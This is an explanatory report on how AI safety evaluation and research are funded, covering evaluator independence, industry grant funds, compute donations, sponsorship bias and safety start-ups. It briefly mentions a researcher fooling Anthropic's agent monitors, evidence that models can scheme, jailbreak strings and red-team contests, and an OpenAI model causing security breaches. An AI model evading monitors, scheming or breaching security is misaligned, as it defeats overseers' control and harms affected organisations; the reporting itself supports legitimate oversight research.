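- One METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic, testing the software that watches its AI agents. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, though they would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes.
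- METR and Redwood found new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system in a similar exercise, which METR published in October 2026.
- METR's randomised trial of AI tools found that experienced programmers consistently overestimated how much the tools helped them, which was awkward for companies that sell them.
- Apollo published what it calls the first evidence that leading models can scheme.

When METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in May 2026, it published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. An appendix to METR (2026) covers what changed after METR and Anthropic talked.

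The evaluators may still have withheld some results because of their ties to the companies. A company may also welcome a report of weaknesses it can fix, since this makes it look open. But the findings the evaluators did publish would be surprising if they simply protected the companies, and Bak-Coleman doesn't point to a result that a donor or former employer distorted.

The donors might push in either direction. Those who fear an AI catastrophe might prefer alarming results, while those with a fortune in AI shares might prefer reassuring ones. Tallinn may fit both descriptions. The best evidence of bias in METR's work is its own admission about unflattering claims and comparisons, and METR attributed that to its need for good relations with the companies, not to its donors.

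Bak-Coleman's argument about trust is stronger. METR wrote its test for the staff on a particular assessment, and he extends it beyond that to donors and whole organisations. Still, many reasonable people would trust an assessment less if they learned that the evaluator's backers owned shares in the company being assessed, and a list of critical findings would not fully reassure them.

### Who else could pay, and who could choose

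The companies could pay into a common fund instead of hiring evaluators directly. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggest in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this spending at $19 billion to $100 billion for each of the largest companies, which would therefore contribute about $10 million to $50 million each. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and move them to another company after a set period.

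Under this plan, a company could no longer reward a friendly evaluator with more work. But the plan relies on the companies' own Frontier Model Forum to start the fund, and a company that joined voluntarily could presumably leave. Koivula and Tlaie also argued that philanthropy was too small and unpredictable to support evaluators. Its size is less of a worry after METR's $71 million, though it may still be unpredictable.

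Governments pay for some testing. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and they estimate that METR has between 21 and 50 employees. The institute's American counterpart is much smaller than the institute. Public funding avoids the problem of donors who own AI shares, although a government that wants AI investment has interests of its own. Government testers seldom publish much about their results, though the British institute publishes more than most. Government testers have had deeper access than most private evaluators, but companies still decide whether to grant it.

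A third option is for a regulator to assign the evaluator and set its fee, so that a company couldn't choose a lenient evaluator or punish a strict one. Brundage and colleagues think this kind of arrangement and payment by insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk, both deserve attention. They don't recommend a particular arrangement because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. They do want a supervisory body like the one the United States created for company auditors after Enron. That body can set standards and punish bad auditors, but American companies still choose and pay their auditors.

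METR already refuses money from AI companies but still depends on their goodwill for access to models, so a legal right of access would probably do more for its independence than another donor. The European Union has taken a small step in this direction. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to undergo independent outside evaluation if they can find qualified evaluators, but signing is voluntary and Meta has not signed.

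Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on this kind of testing, and many experts in the field hold shares in AI companies. A regulator would have to choose from the same small group whose ties worry Bak-Coleman. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that lead auditors not own shares in the company they audit, and that people who have recently left an AI company should, if necessary, work only on narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction.

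## Research grants paid by AI companies

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI already set up a common fund for outside research, the AI Safety Fund, in October 2023 with the help of Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. Together they raised more than $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. Koivula and Tlaie propose a much larger fund, in which each company would be asked to give at least about that much. Company grants like these are separate from the OpenAI Foundation's grants, which draw on its stake in OpenAI.

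### The AI Safety Fund

The companies at first had the Meridian Institute, an independent nonprofit, manage the fund. For the first round, in April 2024, Meridian approached particular researchers instead of holding an open call. It wanted new ways to measure what AI models can do and what harm they might cause, and it planned to publish the results. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the grants could fund only research on models that companies had already released. This spared the companies from opening unreleased models to outsiders, but grantees could find a model's dangers only after the public had access to the model.

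The second round was open to applicants and covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content, such as AI-generated images. In its cybersecurity call, the AI Safety Fund (2024) asked for tests of whether models could find and exploit new weaknesses in software. It also asked for "uplift studies", which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI system's help.

Applications closed in January 2025. In June, Meridian announced that it was shutting down, and the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, took over the fund. That December, the Forum named 11 grantees, chosen from more than 100 proposals. Their awards averaged at least $455,000. Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. Apollo Research is building monitors that look for scheming in an AI agent's outward behaviour, and the University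 of Toronto is studying how punishment might regulate groups of AI agents.

The Forum described the selection only as "a rigorous review process", so it is unclear whether Meridian had finished choosing recipients before it closed. The Forum alone now manages the remaining money and plans to spend it on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks. By 1 November 2026 it had announced no further grants, and Manifund thinks the fund is winding down.

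The AI Safety Fund was tiny compared with the companies' other spending. In March 2025 OpenAI signed a five-year, $11.9 billion contract with CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power (AIwire, 2025). That is about $6.5 million a day, so the whole fund would have covered a day and a half of that one contract. This comparison leaves out what the companies spend on safety research by their own staff. But the fund was one of few options for outsiders who wanted company money without negotiating with an individual company.

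### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute offered another option in July 2025, when it launched the Alignment Project with £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropies. OpenAI, Microsoft and several others joined in February 2026, bringing the total to more than £27 million (about $36 million). OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist when the project began, has a new organisation, Resolution, with a grant from Coefficient Giving worth more than four times the project's total funding.

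The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The winners it described in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* include the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are trying to make the results of training more predictable. Another grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for an AI system designed to have as little agency as possible.

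#### Who chooses

The institute's researchers first judged short proposals on their relevance, feasibility, originality and practical use, and on the strength of the team. A proposal had to pass on all five. Each shortlisted applicant then spent three or four weeks improving the proposal with one of these researchers, called a research sponsor. A separate panel assessed the full applications, and a selection board made the decisions. The institute kept sponsors off the panel because they might favour proposals they had helped to write.

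The AI Security Institute, a public body, ran the selection for the Alignment Project, but the companies funding it could take part. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* states that each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". Anthropic was a backer from the start and could have done this in the first round. OpenAI and Microsoft joined publicly only when the institute announced the awards, so they probably had little influence on them.

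The advisory board also has ties to AI companies. It includes Sydney Levine, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Bengio, whose own nonprofit won a grant, is also on the board. The institute said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards, and the advisers are separate from the panel that assessed applications.

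#### Who owns the results

Grant recipients own the intellectual property they create. In exchange, they give the project a free worldwide licence to use it and to license it to others, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). The institute could presumably pass these rights to a company in the coalition. These terms are still better for researchers than Epoch AI's contract for FrontierMath, under which OpenAI owned the problems.

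The institute decides on publication restrictions case by case, depending on who is paying and what the project is about. For-profit applicants may get an investment instead of a grant, in which case the investor receives shares and may want some findings kept confidential.

The project covers all eligible costs, including some overhead, but normally pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient has reported on its progress. Universities can usually wait for the money, but a small nonprofit without reserves would have trouble paying its staff in the meantime. The institute may make one payment in advance if the need is great enough. If a researcher moves to another university, the grant ends.

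The institute promised a second round for summer 2026, but now says on its page on *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme that year is unlikely. It expects to run other academic grants. Since 2023, the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project have each held only one open application round that led to awards, so a researcher could not plan a career around them.

### Offers from single companies

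Google DeepMind is one of five partners in the 2026 call for research on what happens when many AI agents interact. The call offers up to $10 million in total, about as much as the AI Safety Fund raised. Schmidt Sciences runs it, which puts some distance between the company and the applicants. Google DeepMind listed four subjects in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026): realistic test environments, the behaviour of large groups of agents, the systems agents use to identify and trust one another, and ways to monitor and control agents. The partners had announced no awards by 1 November.

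The funders shaped these questions before anyone applied. The Cooperative AI Foundation says in *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* that three recent works inspired the call, one each from Google DeepMind, the British research agency ARIA and the foundation itself. All three organisations are partners in the call. It is not improper for funders to have a research agenda, and the subject does seem neglected, but a researcher who thought the risks lay elsewhere would have had to seek other funding.

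Mercor, which sells experts' work for training AI models, announced a $5 million safety fund in September 2026. The fund pays for researchers' time, AI model use, conference expenses and the work of experts on Mercor's platform. Applicants must be based in the United States or Britain, and the award goes to their institution. These conditions exclude many of the independent researchers whom the Long-Term Future Fund used to support. According to Manifund, small start-ups can apply only if they "do not sell AI training data", a condition that excludes Mercor's competitors.

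The chipmaker NVIDIA has made by far the largest of these offers. In October 2026 it promised British academic laboratories computing power that it valued at $250 million, or $50 million a year for five years, according to *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (The News International, 2026). Researchers will use it to test AI agents and find ways to make them safer. Imperial College London is one of the beneficiaries, and its student newspaper reported in *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026) that researchers will get access through British cloud companies that work with NVIDIA.

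### Why computing power is not the same as cash

NVIDIA's offer appears to be 25 times the size of the AI Safety Fund. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) describes the support as computing capacity rather than grant payments, so the universities or other donors will have to pay the researchers who use it.

As a rough guide, MATS's rates for technical fellows are $16,000 a month for computing and a monthly stipend of $6,400. At those rates, $50 million a year would pay for computing for about 260 British researchers, and their stipends would cost another $20 million. A laboratory that trained large models would need far fewer people for the same amount of computing. The offer is worth most to groups that have staff but are short of computing, and very little to a new organisation trying to make its first hire.

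The stated value of donated computing capacity can also be misleading. A company usually values its gift at the price a customer would pay, but giving away capacity that would otherwise go unused costs the company much less. For example, NVIDIA has agreed to buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave fails to sell. A donor that has already paid for capacity like this gives up little by lending it to a university. Someone who received $50 million in cash, unlike a recipient of donated capacity, could look for a better price, save part of the money for next year or hire an engineer instead of buying chips.

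Credits can also influence what researchers study. In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that had recently released two models for anyone to download, offered up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on such models. Researchers would spend the credits on Tinker, the company's own service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). The research could well be useful, but the offer also introduces possible future customers to Tinker. A team with credits for one company's models has a reason to study those models even if another company's are more worrying.

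The Alignment Project avoids some of these problems by offering both cash and computing. When the project launched, DIGIT reported that up to £5 million of the support would be cloud computing credits. Applicants can ask for the mix their project needs. Academics who could never afford a large experiment may find this more useful than a slightly larger cash grant.

### What sponsorship does to findings

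Medicine has much more experience of companies paying for research on their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is a review of the evidence, written for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical research. It covered 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored drug or device studies with studies that had other sponsors. The review combined their results as risk ratios, where a ratio above 1 means that the outcome was more common in the industry-sponsored studies.

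| Outcome | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the sponsor | 1.27 (1.17–1.37) | 25 |
| Results on harms favour the sponsor | 1.37 (0.64–2.93) | 4 |
| Overall conclusions favour the sponsor | 1.34 (1.19–1.51) | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 (0.70–0.98) | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 (1.05–1.50) | 13 |

If 50 of 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of 100 industry-sponsored studies did. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of this evidence as moderate and the quality of the evidence on conclusions as low. The figure for harms is too uncertain to show a difference.

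The industry studies were better at blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who got which treatment, and the review found no difference in how they assigned patients to treatments or followed them up. Lundh and colleagues concluded that sponsorship causes a bias that these usual checks miss. TranspariMED (2017) noted in its account of the review that a sponsor can influence a study before it begins by choosing the research question. For instance, a company might compare its drug with a weak alternative, and could then do every later step properly.

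#### How far this applies to AI

Some company-funded AI research closely resembles a drug trial, especially when a company pays an evaluator to test the company's own model. AI testers have more freedom than most medical researchers to choose the tasks, the instructions given to the model and the score that counts as dangerous, so bias could be larger and harder to detect than in medicine.

The medical studies are a weaker comparison for grants from the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project, because companies carried out many of those studies themselves, whereas these grants go to outsiders. Many of the funded projects also don't evaluate a product. Bergemann and Morris's economic theory, for example, will not make one company's model look safer than another's. Pooling money from rival companies also helps guard against bias, because a bad result for one company may be welcome to the others.

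But all of the companies would benefit if policymakers believed that testing and technical fixes were enough and that the companies could keep building more powerful models. Pooling their money does not counter this shared interest, because a fund could choose its grantees fairly and let them publish everything, yet never fund research into whether the companies should stop building such models.

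A sponsor's influence also depends on how much the recipient needs the money. An average award from the AI Safety Fund would be about 1.5% of the $30 million that FAR.AI announced for 2025, so FAR.AI could risk losing the companies' goodwill. A professor who relied on the same award to pay the only two people in a laboratory would have more reason to avoid that risk.

#### Evidence from AI research

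Direct evidence from AI includes individual cases in which ties to companies affected researchers' work. OpenAI's contract delayed Epoch AI's disclosure of who had paid for FrontierMath, though the complaint was about secrecy and access to the solutions, not a false result. METR takes no company money but still left some unflattering claims out of a report, so refusing grants removes only part of the pressure.

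These cases show that influence is possible, but not how common it is. Finding that out would require comparing many company-funded studies with similar studies that had other funders, as the medical researchers did. If the true difference were as large as in the medical results on effectiveness (64% favourable against 50%), a standard statistical test would need about 200 studies of each kind to have a good chance of detecting it. The AI Safety Fund's latest round paid for 11 projects, nearly all on different questions.

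## Safety start-ups: what can be sold and why most safety work cannot

A company that funds outside safety research can stop at any time. A customer who needs a product has a stronger reason to keep paying, so some AI safety groups have tried to support themselves through sales and investment instead of donations. Few have found this easy, for reasons economists worked out long before AI safety became a concern.

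### A good result that loses money

A public good is something people benefit from whether or not they pay, and that one person can use without leaving less for anyone else. A published method for making AI systems follow instructions is an example. Any developer can copy it, and everyone is a little safer when developers do.

Suppose a research team could spend $5 million to find a safety method that would reduce the risk of a disaster by enough to be worth $1 billion to the world. An AI company that used the method would gain only $2 million, mostly from fewer embarrassing failures. The research would be worth $200 to the world for every dollar spent, but it would fail as a business because no company would pay more than $2 million for the method, and the team would lose at least $3 million.

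If the team sold the method to five developers for $2 million each, it would bring in $10 million, for a profit of $5 million. But to break even, it needs at least three of them to pay almost everything the method is worth to them, and each would rather wait for the others to pay and then read the paper. Another difficulty, which the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962, is that buyers can't tell what a piece of information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to buy it. Patents solve this problem for new drugs but are much less useful for a training method, because outsiders can't see how a company trains its models and so can't tell who is copying.

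Even if all five developers paid in full, their $10 million would be 1% of what the method is worth. The other $990 million in benefits goes to people who had no part in the sale. Shared among eight billion people, the full $1 billion comes to about 12 cents each, which is too little for anyone to negotiate a contract over. Taxes and gifts usually fund this kind of work instead. Coefficient Giving advertises Project Tailwind, its search for founders, as a chance to solve problems "that no one owns", which is close to an economist's description of them.

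Keeping the method secret makes it easier to sell but less useful. If the team sold it exclusively to one of five equally important developers, the other four would go on building riskier systems. Perhaps $800 million of the benefit would be lost, and the team might still not cover its costs.

### Powerful customers and other people's losses

Tools that matter only for the most advanced models have a handful of possible buyers. Each buyer has its own safety staff, paid from sales and investment, who can often build a similar tool once they know it is possible. Buyers can also hire the researchers who built the original, which may leave a small start-up with nothing to sell.

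Selling tests has a different problem because the client usually wants to pass. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions, and many did not want an honest audit. In an experiment published in 2013 by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, some factories got a randomly chosen auditor. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

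Companies also have too little incentive to pay for preventing very large harms, because they can't lose more than they are worth. If an AI company worth $100 billion had a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage would be $1 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss would be at most $100 million a year. A safety measure that removed the danger for $300 million a year would therefore be worthwhile for society but not for the company's shareholders. This gap widens as the possible disaster gets bigger, so the market is weakest for the work that AI safety organisations care about most.

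These calculations also assume that the company believes the estimate. Businesses set budgets partly by looking at past losses, such as the local crime figures a burglar alarm salesman can quote, but nobody has records of past AI catastrophes.

### What customers do pay for

Companies buy safety work when they would suffer the harm it is meant to prevent, which explains most of what safety start-ups have sold. For example, a bank whose chatbot leaks account details faces angry customers and perhaps a fine, so it will pay someone to attack the chatbot before anyone else does.

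| Product | What the customer avoids | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Security testing | Stolen data, hijacked AI agents | Dangers the customer's own use would not reveal |
| Monitoring | Costly mistakes by AI agents | Models that can evade the monitor |
| Interpretability tools | Failures nobody can explain or fix | Parts of the model the tools can't yet read |
| Reliability software | Tasks that stop halfway | Whether the task was a good idea |
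| Compliance | Fines and lost contracts | Risks that no rule mentions |

Security is the most established of these markets. In 2025 three large security companies bought start-ups that protect AI systems: Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, Check Point bought Lakera, and F5 bought CalypsoAI for $180 million. The start-ups' customers were mostly ordinary businesses with the usual worries about data and hackers.

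Companies that sell reliability can be worth far more. Temporal, a Seattle company, makes software that keeps AI agents and other long-running programs from breaking partway through a job. *Inside Temporal's journey to a $12.55B valuation* (Bishop, 2026) reports that investors valued the company at $2.5 billion in 2025 and $12.55 billion a year later. The later figure is nearly seven times what all the funders on Manifund's list expect to give to AI safety in 2026, though a company's value isn't directly comparable to a year's donations. Temporal is not a safety start-up, and its success is weak evidence about the demand for safety. Software that helps an agent finish its work will also help it finish harmful work unless something else stops it. Temporal's founders openly acknowledge that their technology has limits when agents misbehave.

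### Goodfire

Goodfire, a public benefit corporation in San Francisco that works on interpretability, comes closest to selling the kind of research that donors have paid for. It raised $50 million in April 2025, with Anthropic among the investors, and another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

Much of Goodfire's early work had little to do with catastrophes. The Japanese online retailer Rakuten used its methods to detect personal information in messages to an AI agent, and the Arc Institute, a biology research centre, worked with it to study what a model trained on DNA had learned. These projects may well have improved Goodfire's tools, but the customers wanted help with privacy and biology.

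In summer 2026 a customer, OpenAI, had a problem much closer to Goodfire's purpose. Its staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside OpenAI, and its leaders, including the chief executive Sam Altman, spoke to Goodfire several times. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for at least four times its February valuation.

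This case differs from the example of the $5 million method that nobody would buy for more than $2 million, which it seems to contradict, because the harm had already happened, partly to OpenAI, and because the company would also have been acquiring a team. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. A rich company will pay a great deal for a team that can produce new findings because such teams are scarce, whereas findings already published are free to everyone.

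A sale would have been very good for Goodfire's investors, but it is less clear whether it would have made AI safer. OpenAI might have used Goodfire's tools on some of the world's most powerful models, where they would matter most. It might also have kept them from its competitors, including Anthropic, which had helped fund Goodfire's growth.

### Irregular, Gray Swan and Conjecture

Irregular, an Israeli-founded company previously called Pattern Labs, tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and how well they resist such attacks. In September 2025 it announced $80 million of investment led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. OpenAI and Anthropic have both cited its tests in the safety documents they publish with new models. Of these companies, Irregular has probably come closest to being paid for reducing catastrophic risk, since a model that could attack power grids or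 hospitals would endanger people who had never used it. The developers buy such tests partly because their own safety policies call for them, and they could buy fewer if they rewrote those policies.

Gray Swan came out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, where its founders found strings of text that made chatbots ignore their safety rules. The company sells protection against such attacks and runs public contests with prize money for people who break AI models. In a 2025 contest held with the UK's AI Security Institute, entrants made about 1.8 million attempts to make 22 AI agents break their rules. More than 60,000 attempts worked, or roughly one in 30, so an attacker who can keep trying is likely to succeed.

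Gray Swan's customers are paying for security, but stopping people from getting round a model's refusals also reduces larger risks, such as someone using the model to help make a weapon. The field is also small. Zico Kolter, one of Gray Swan's founders, sits on the board of OpenAI, which is an obvious customer for the company's services.

Conjecture had the most ambitious plan of the four. Connor Leahy and two colleagues started it in London in 2022 to do alignment research, and meant to fund it by selling products built on language models. Early investors included Sam Bankman-Fried and the Collison brothers, who founded the payments company Stripe. One early product, Verbalize, transcribed speech.

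Conjecture's transcription product had no safety purpose of its own and was meant to raise money for research, as a charity's second-hand shop does for the charity. This can work if the business makes a profit without taking up everyone's time, but it was hard for a small company with expensive staff, competing with much larger AI companies on an ordinary product. Within a year, Conjecture had also moved its research from a mixture of interpretability and theory to "cognitive emulation", a plan to build AI systems that reason in steps people can follow. Such systems might appeal to businesses as well as to safety researchers, so the same work could serve both research and sales. Leahy meanwhile became better known for campaigning for limits on advanced AI, which is not something a company can sell.

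### The case for a company

The simplest argument for starting a company is that it can raise money from investors. Goodfire's $150 million round was almost as large as Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution, and investors provided the money without asking whether this was the best way to help the world. If investors fund work that makes AI safer because they hope to profit from it, donors can spend their money on work that nobody will invest in.

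Start-ups can offer shares to attract researchers, and charities have nothing similar. A researcher with half a percent of Goodfire would have held about $6 million on paper at the February valuation, and $25 million at a price of $5 billion. AI companies also offer shares, so a safety group that recruits from them has to give people some reason to leave besides conscience.

Customers also give feedback that donors don't. A company that sells software for monitoring AI agents soon learns whether engineers switch it off because it raises too many false alarms. The company also sees thousands of real agents at work, while an academic might have a few dozen artificial tests. Sales are fairly good evidence that people can use a product, but weak evidence of how much it reduces catastrophic risk.

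A safety technique has no effect until someone adopts it. Many research papers end with a promising result and some code that nobody maintains. A company has engineers to maintain the code and salespeople to persuade reluctant managers to use it. Once a tool is on sale at a known price, a regulator who wants to require it no longer has to rely on the industry's claim that it can't be built.

Finally, sales can free an organisation from dependence on donors. An evaluator with 500 business customers could displease any one of them, or Coefficient, without endangering its finances. Hardly any safety group is in that position now.

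### How sales change the work

The usual worry about companies is that paid work will displace their safety research. A start-up might take a contract to cover salaries, hire two engineers to carry it out, and then need another contract to keep them. Each step is sensible, but after three years most of the staff may be improving a product for banks while the research the founders cared about is postponed. Donors can also distort an organisation's work, but a donor who wants to reduce catastrophic risk at least pushes it roughly towards that goal.

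Investors add to the pressure, because those who paid $1.25 billion for a company expect it to become worth several times that, which requires large markets. The largest markets are for making AI more useful, so a product built to catch dangerous behaviour may end up mainly making agents dependable enough to do more jobs. This could still be good for safety, but it could also encourage companies to hand important work to systems that nobody properly understands.

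A company's legal form offers limited protection for its mission. The directors of a public benefit corporation decide how much weight to give its stated purpose, and shareholders usually choose the directors. Apollo Research reserved board seats for people who may put its mission first, but those seats are a minority of the board.

Even if a company never drifts from its safety mission, its work may add little, because someone else would probably have built any product that sells well. A gifted safety researcher who spends five years on a tool to stop chatbots leaking data may have made it available only six months sooner, and has not spent those years on a problem that the market will never solve. A founder can answer that six months matter when AI is advancing quickly, or that a safety-minded team will build a better version. Those answers are good for a product that monitors powerful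 agents but weak for a transcription product.

### Creating demand by law

A government can change what customers are willing to buy. Since the 1930s, American law has required companies that sell shares to the public to have outside accountants check their accounts. Some companies had already been paying for audits because investors trusted audited accounts more, but the law guaranteed the accounting profession thousands of clients.

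A similar rule for AI could require an outside safety test before a company releases a powerful model. The developer would then pay for the test to sell the model, even if it did not care about the harm. Firms such as Irregular and Apollo could plan years ahead and hire accordingly.

Liability law can raise the price developers are willing to pay for a safety method. In the earlier example, each developer gained $2 million from the method. If courts made developers pay for more of the damage they caused, and each one's gain rose to $6 million, a single sale would cover the $5 million cost. Developers would still prefer someone else to pay for the research, but at least one of them would have reason to fund it without waiting for the others.

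However, accounting is easier to regulate by law than AI safety. Auditors compare a company's records with detailed rules, developed over decades, about what counts as income or debt. There is no agreed test for whether a model would deceive its developers. A law passed too early could create a thriving market for tests chosen because they are cheap to run and easy to pass. Even in accounting, after the Enron scandal, Congress had to bar auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Gujarat's experience suggests going further and not letting clients choose their auditors.

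### Creating demand through insurance

Insurers can do some of the same work without a new law. Suppose a company buys $100 million of cover for damage caused by its AI agents, and the insurer thinks there is a 2% chance each year of having to pay all of it. The cover has to cost at least $2 million a year. If testing and repairs halve the chance, the insurer can charge $1 million a year less, and the company should be willing to spend up to that much on them. The insurer also wants honest test results, because it pays for the damage if the AI agents fail.

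The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company is trying to build a business on this idea. Its founders include Rajiv Dattani, who sits on METR's board. The company has written a standard for AI agents, arranges for testers to check products against it, and helps those that pass get insurance. It raised $15 million in 2025.

Other insurers have moved away from covering AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business cover. This may help the specialists, since a business whose ordinary policy no longer covers such harm has a reason to seek separate cover and to prove that its systems are safe enough to insure at a good price.

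Insurance works best for losses that are frequent enough to count and small enough to pay. An insurer can estimate how often AI customer service agents will promise refunds they shouldn't, but not the chance that an AI system will help someone start a pandemic, and it couldn't pay for the damage if that happened. American law requires nuclear plant operators to carry insurance but limits the industry's total liability, because no insurer would cover the worst possible accident. A similar scheme for AI would create customers for safety work, but it would leave the public to bear the largest losses, so developers would still spend too little on preventing them.

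### Halcyon Futures and other investors with a mission

Some funders back companies because they want the work to exist, and treat any profit as a bonus. Halcyon Futures, a nonprofit, makes grants, invests in companies and helps start new organisations. Its chief executive, Mike McCormick, was previously a partner at GPV, a venture capital firm that managed more than $1 billion, according to MATS's *Mike McCormick*. Halcyon's investments and new ventures focus on cyber defence, biosecurity, and ways to verify and control advanced AI, according to MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)*.

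Halcyon can match the type of funding to the project. Manifund reports that Halcyon offers up to $500,000 to someone changing career, up to $3 million to start a nonprofit, and investments in companies of up to $5 million, "and sometimes much more". People can contact Halcyon only by email. It has invested in Asymmetric Security, a start-up that raised $4.2 million from a group of investors in January 2026, according to Founder Lodge's *Halcyon Futures*.

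Halcyon says it has helped launch 30 organisations and companies, which have since raised $500 million from others. That averages nearly $17 million each, though a few large successes could account for most of it. The total shows that Halcyon picks founders whom other funders like, but it doesn't measure how many would have succeeded without Halcyon, or how much of the money pays for work that reduces catastrophic risk.

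BlueDot Impact works with people at an earlier stage. It runs a five-day Incubator Week in San Francisco and offers up to $200,000 to participants whose pitch it backs. The first 50 participants have raised more than $10 million from other sources. BlueDot can fund companies in some cases. In October 2026, BlueDot and Entrepreneurs First, which finds and invests in new founders, announced the Fulcrum programme. Participants start with a seven-day challenge and may then receive a grant from one partner or an investment from the other.

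Founders are often unsure whether they need donations or investment. One team that wanted to build a platform for automating alignment research asked for $400,000, mainly to pay three technical co-founders, and was willing to take it in either form. The two are quite different for a funder, who might get an investment back.

#### When should a donor invest?

American private foundations can invest in a company as part of their charitable work by making a program-related investment, which can be a loan or a purchase of shares. Its main purpose must be charitable, and making money can't be a significant one. The investment counts towards the roughly 5% of assets that a foundation must distribute each year, as Nutter's *The Real Impact (Fall 2026)* (2026) explains, whereas buying ordinary shares for the endowment does not. If the money comes back, the foundation has to distribute it again. Anderson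 and Brown (2026), in *A grant isn’t always the right tool*, argue that these investments let foundations do more with the same capital, yet only a small fraction of foundations use them.

The $5 million safety method shows why investing can appeal to donors. A $5 million grant to the team produces $1 billion of benefit. If the donor invests the $5 million instead and gets back the $2 million from the team's one sale, the same benefit costs only $3 million, and the donor can use the $2 million elsewhere.

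Investing in a safety start-up makes a difference only if nobody else would have put up the money. Hillebrandt and Halstead's *Donating effectively is usually better than Impact Investing* sets two tests for an investment meant to do good. The company must do good (enterprise impact), and the investment must cause something that would not otherwise have happened (additionality). The paper concludes that donating can do ten times as much good as this kind of investing on its own. That comparison was about charity in general, and AI safety may be an exception because it is a young field with few specialist investors. Still, the two tests are hard to pass together, because a company with good commercial prospects can usually find ordinary investors, and one with poor prospects probably needs a grant.

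By these tests, a mission-driven investor can add little to a company like Temporal, and probably not much to Goodfire's later rounds. It can do more at the start, when a product has no customers and a venture capitalist would tell the founders to come back in a year. It may also accept conditions that other investors would refuse, such as letting a company publish its best safety results for competitors to use.

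### Coefficient's shares and the malaria charity

Coefficient Giving has bought shares in companies before, including some outside AI. It recommended investing $899,999 in Kainomyx, which is developing malaria drugs, after an earlier investment in 2021, according to Longterm Wiki's *Kainomyx — Antimalarial Drug (2025)*. It now plans to invest much more in AI and biosecurity, and expects those investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, Manifund reports, though grants will remain its main way of giving.

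On 22 October 2026 Coefficient announced that, by default, it will give the shares straight away to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), a British charity that pays for mosquito nets. AMF's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) says that some of the most important safety work happens in companies, and that investing lets Coefficient support it on a large scale while returning part of the value to philanthropy. It adds that giving the shares away keeps Coefficient from profiting from the AI policy work it funds.

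Suppose Coefficient puts $10 million into a company that sells safety tests, and the shares eventually sell for $30 million. AMF gets the whole $30 million. Coefficient gets the safety work, as it would have with a grant, and any profit goes to a cause that AI laws are unlikely to affect. AMF can't spend the money yet because shares in a young company are hard to sell, and they may end up worthless. It told its donors that the gift "will not produce cash for some time".

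The rule has two drawbacks. Profits from successful safety companies will pay for nets rather than more safety research, so the AI programme can't recycle its money as the example of the $5 million method suggested. Coefficient also gives up any influence the shares would have carried. If a company drifted from its purpose, a shareholder who cared about safety could object and perhaps vote against the directors. AMF's expertise is in distributing nets, and it has no particular reason to notice when an AI monitoring company is drifting. Coefficient could protect itself by writing conditions into the investment before it gives the shares away.

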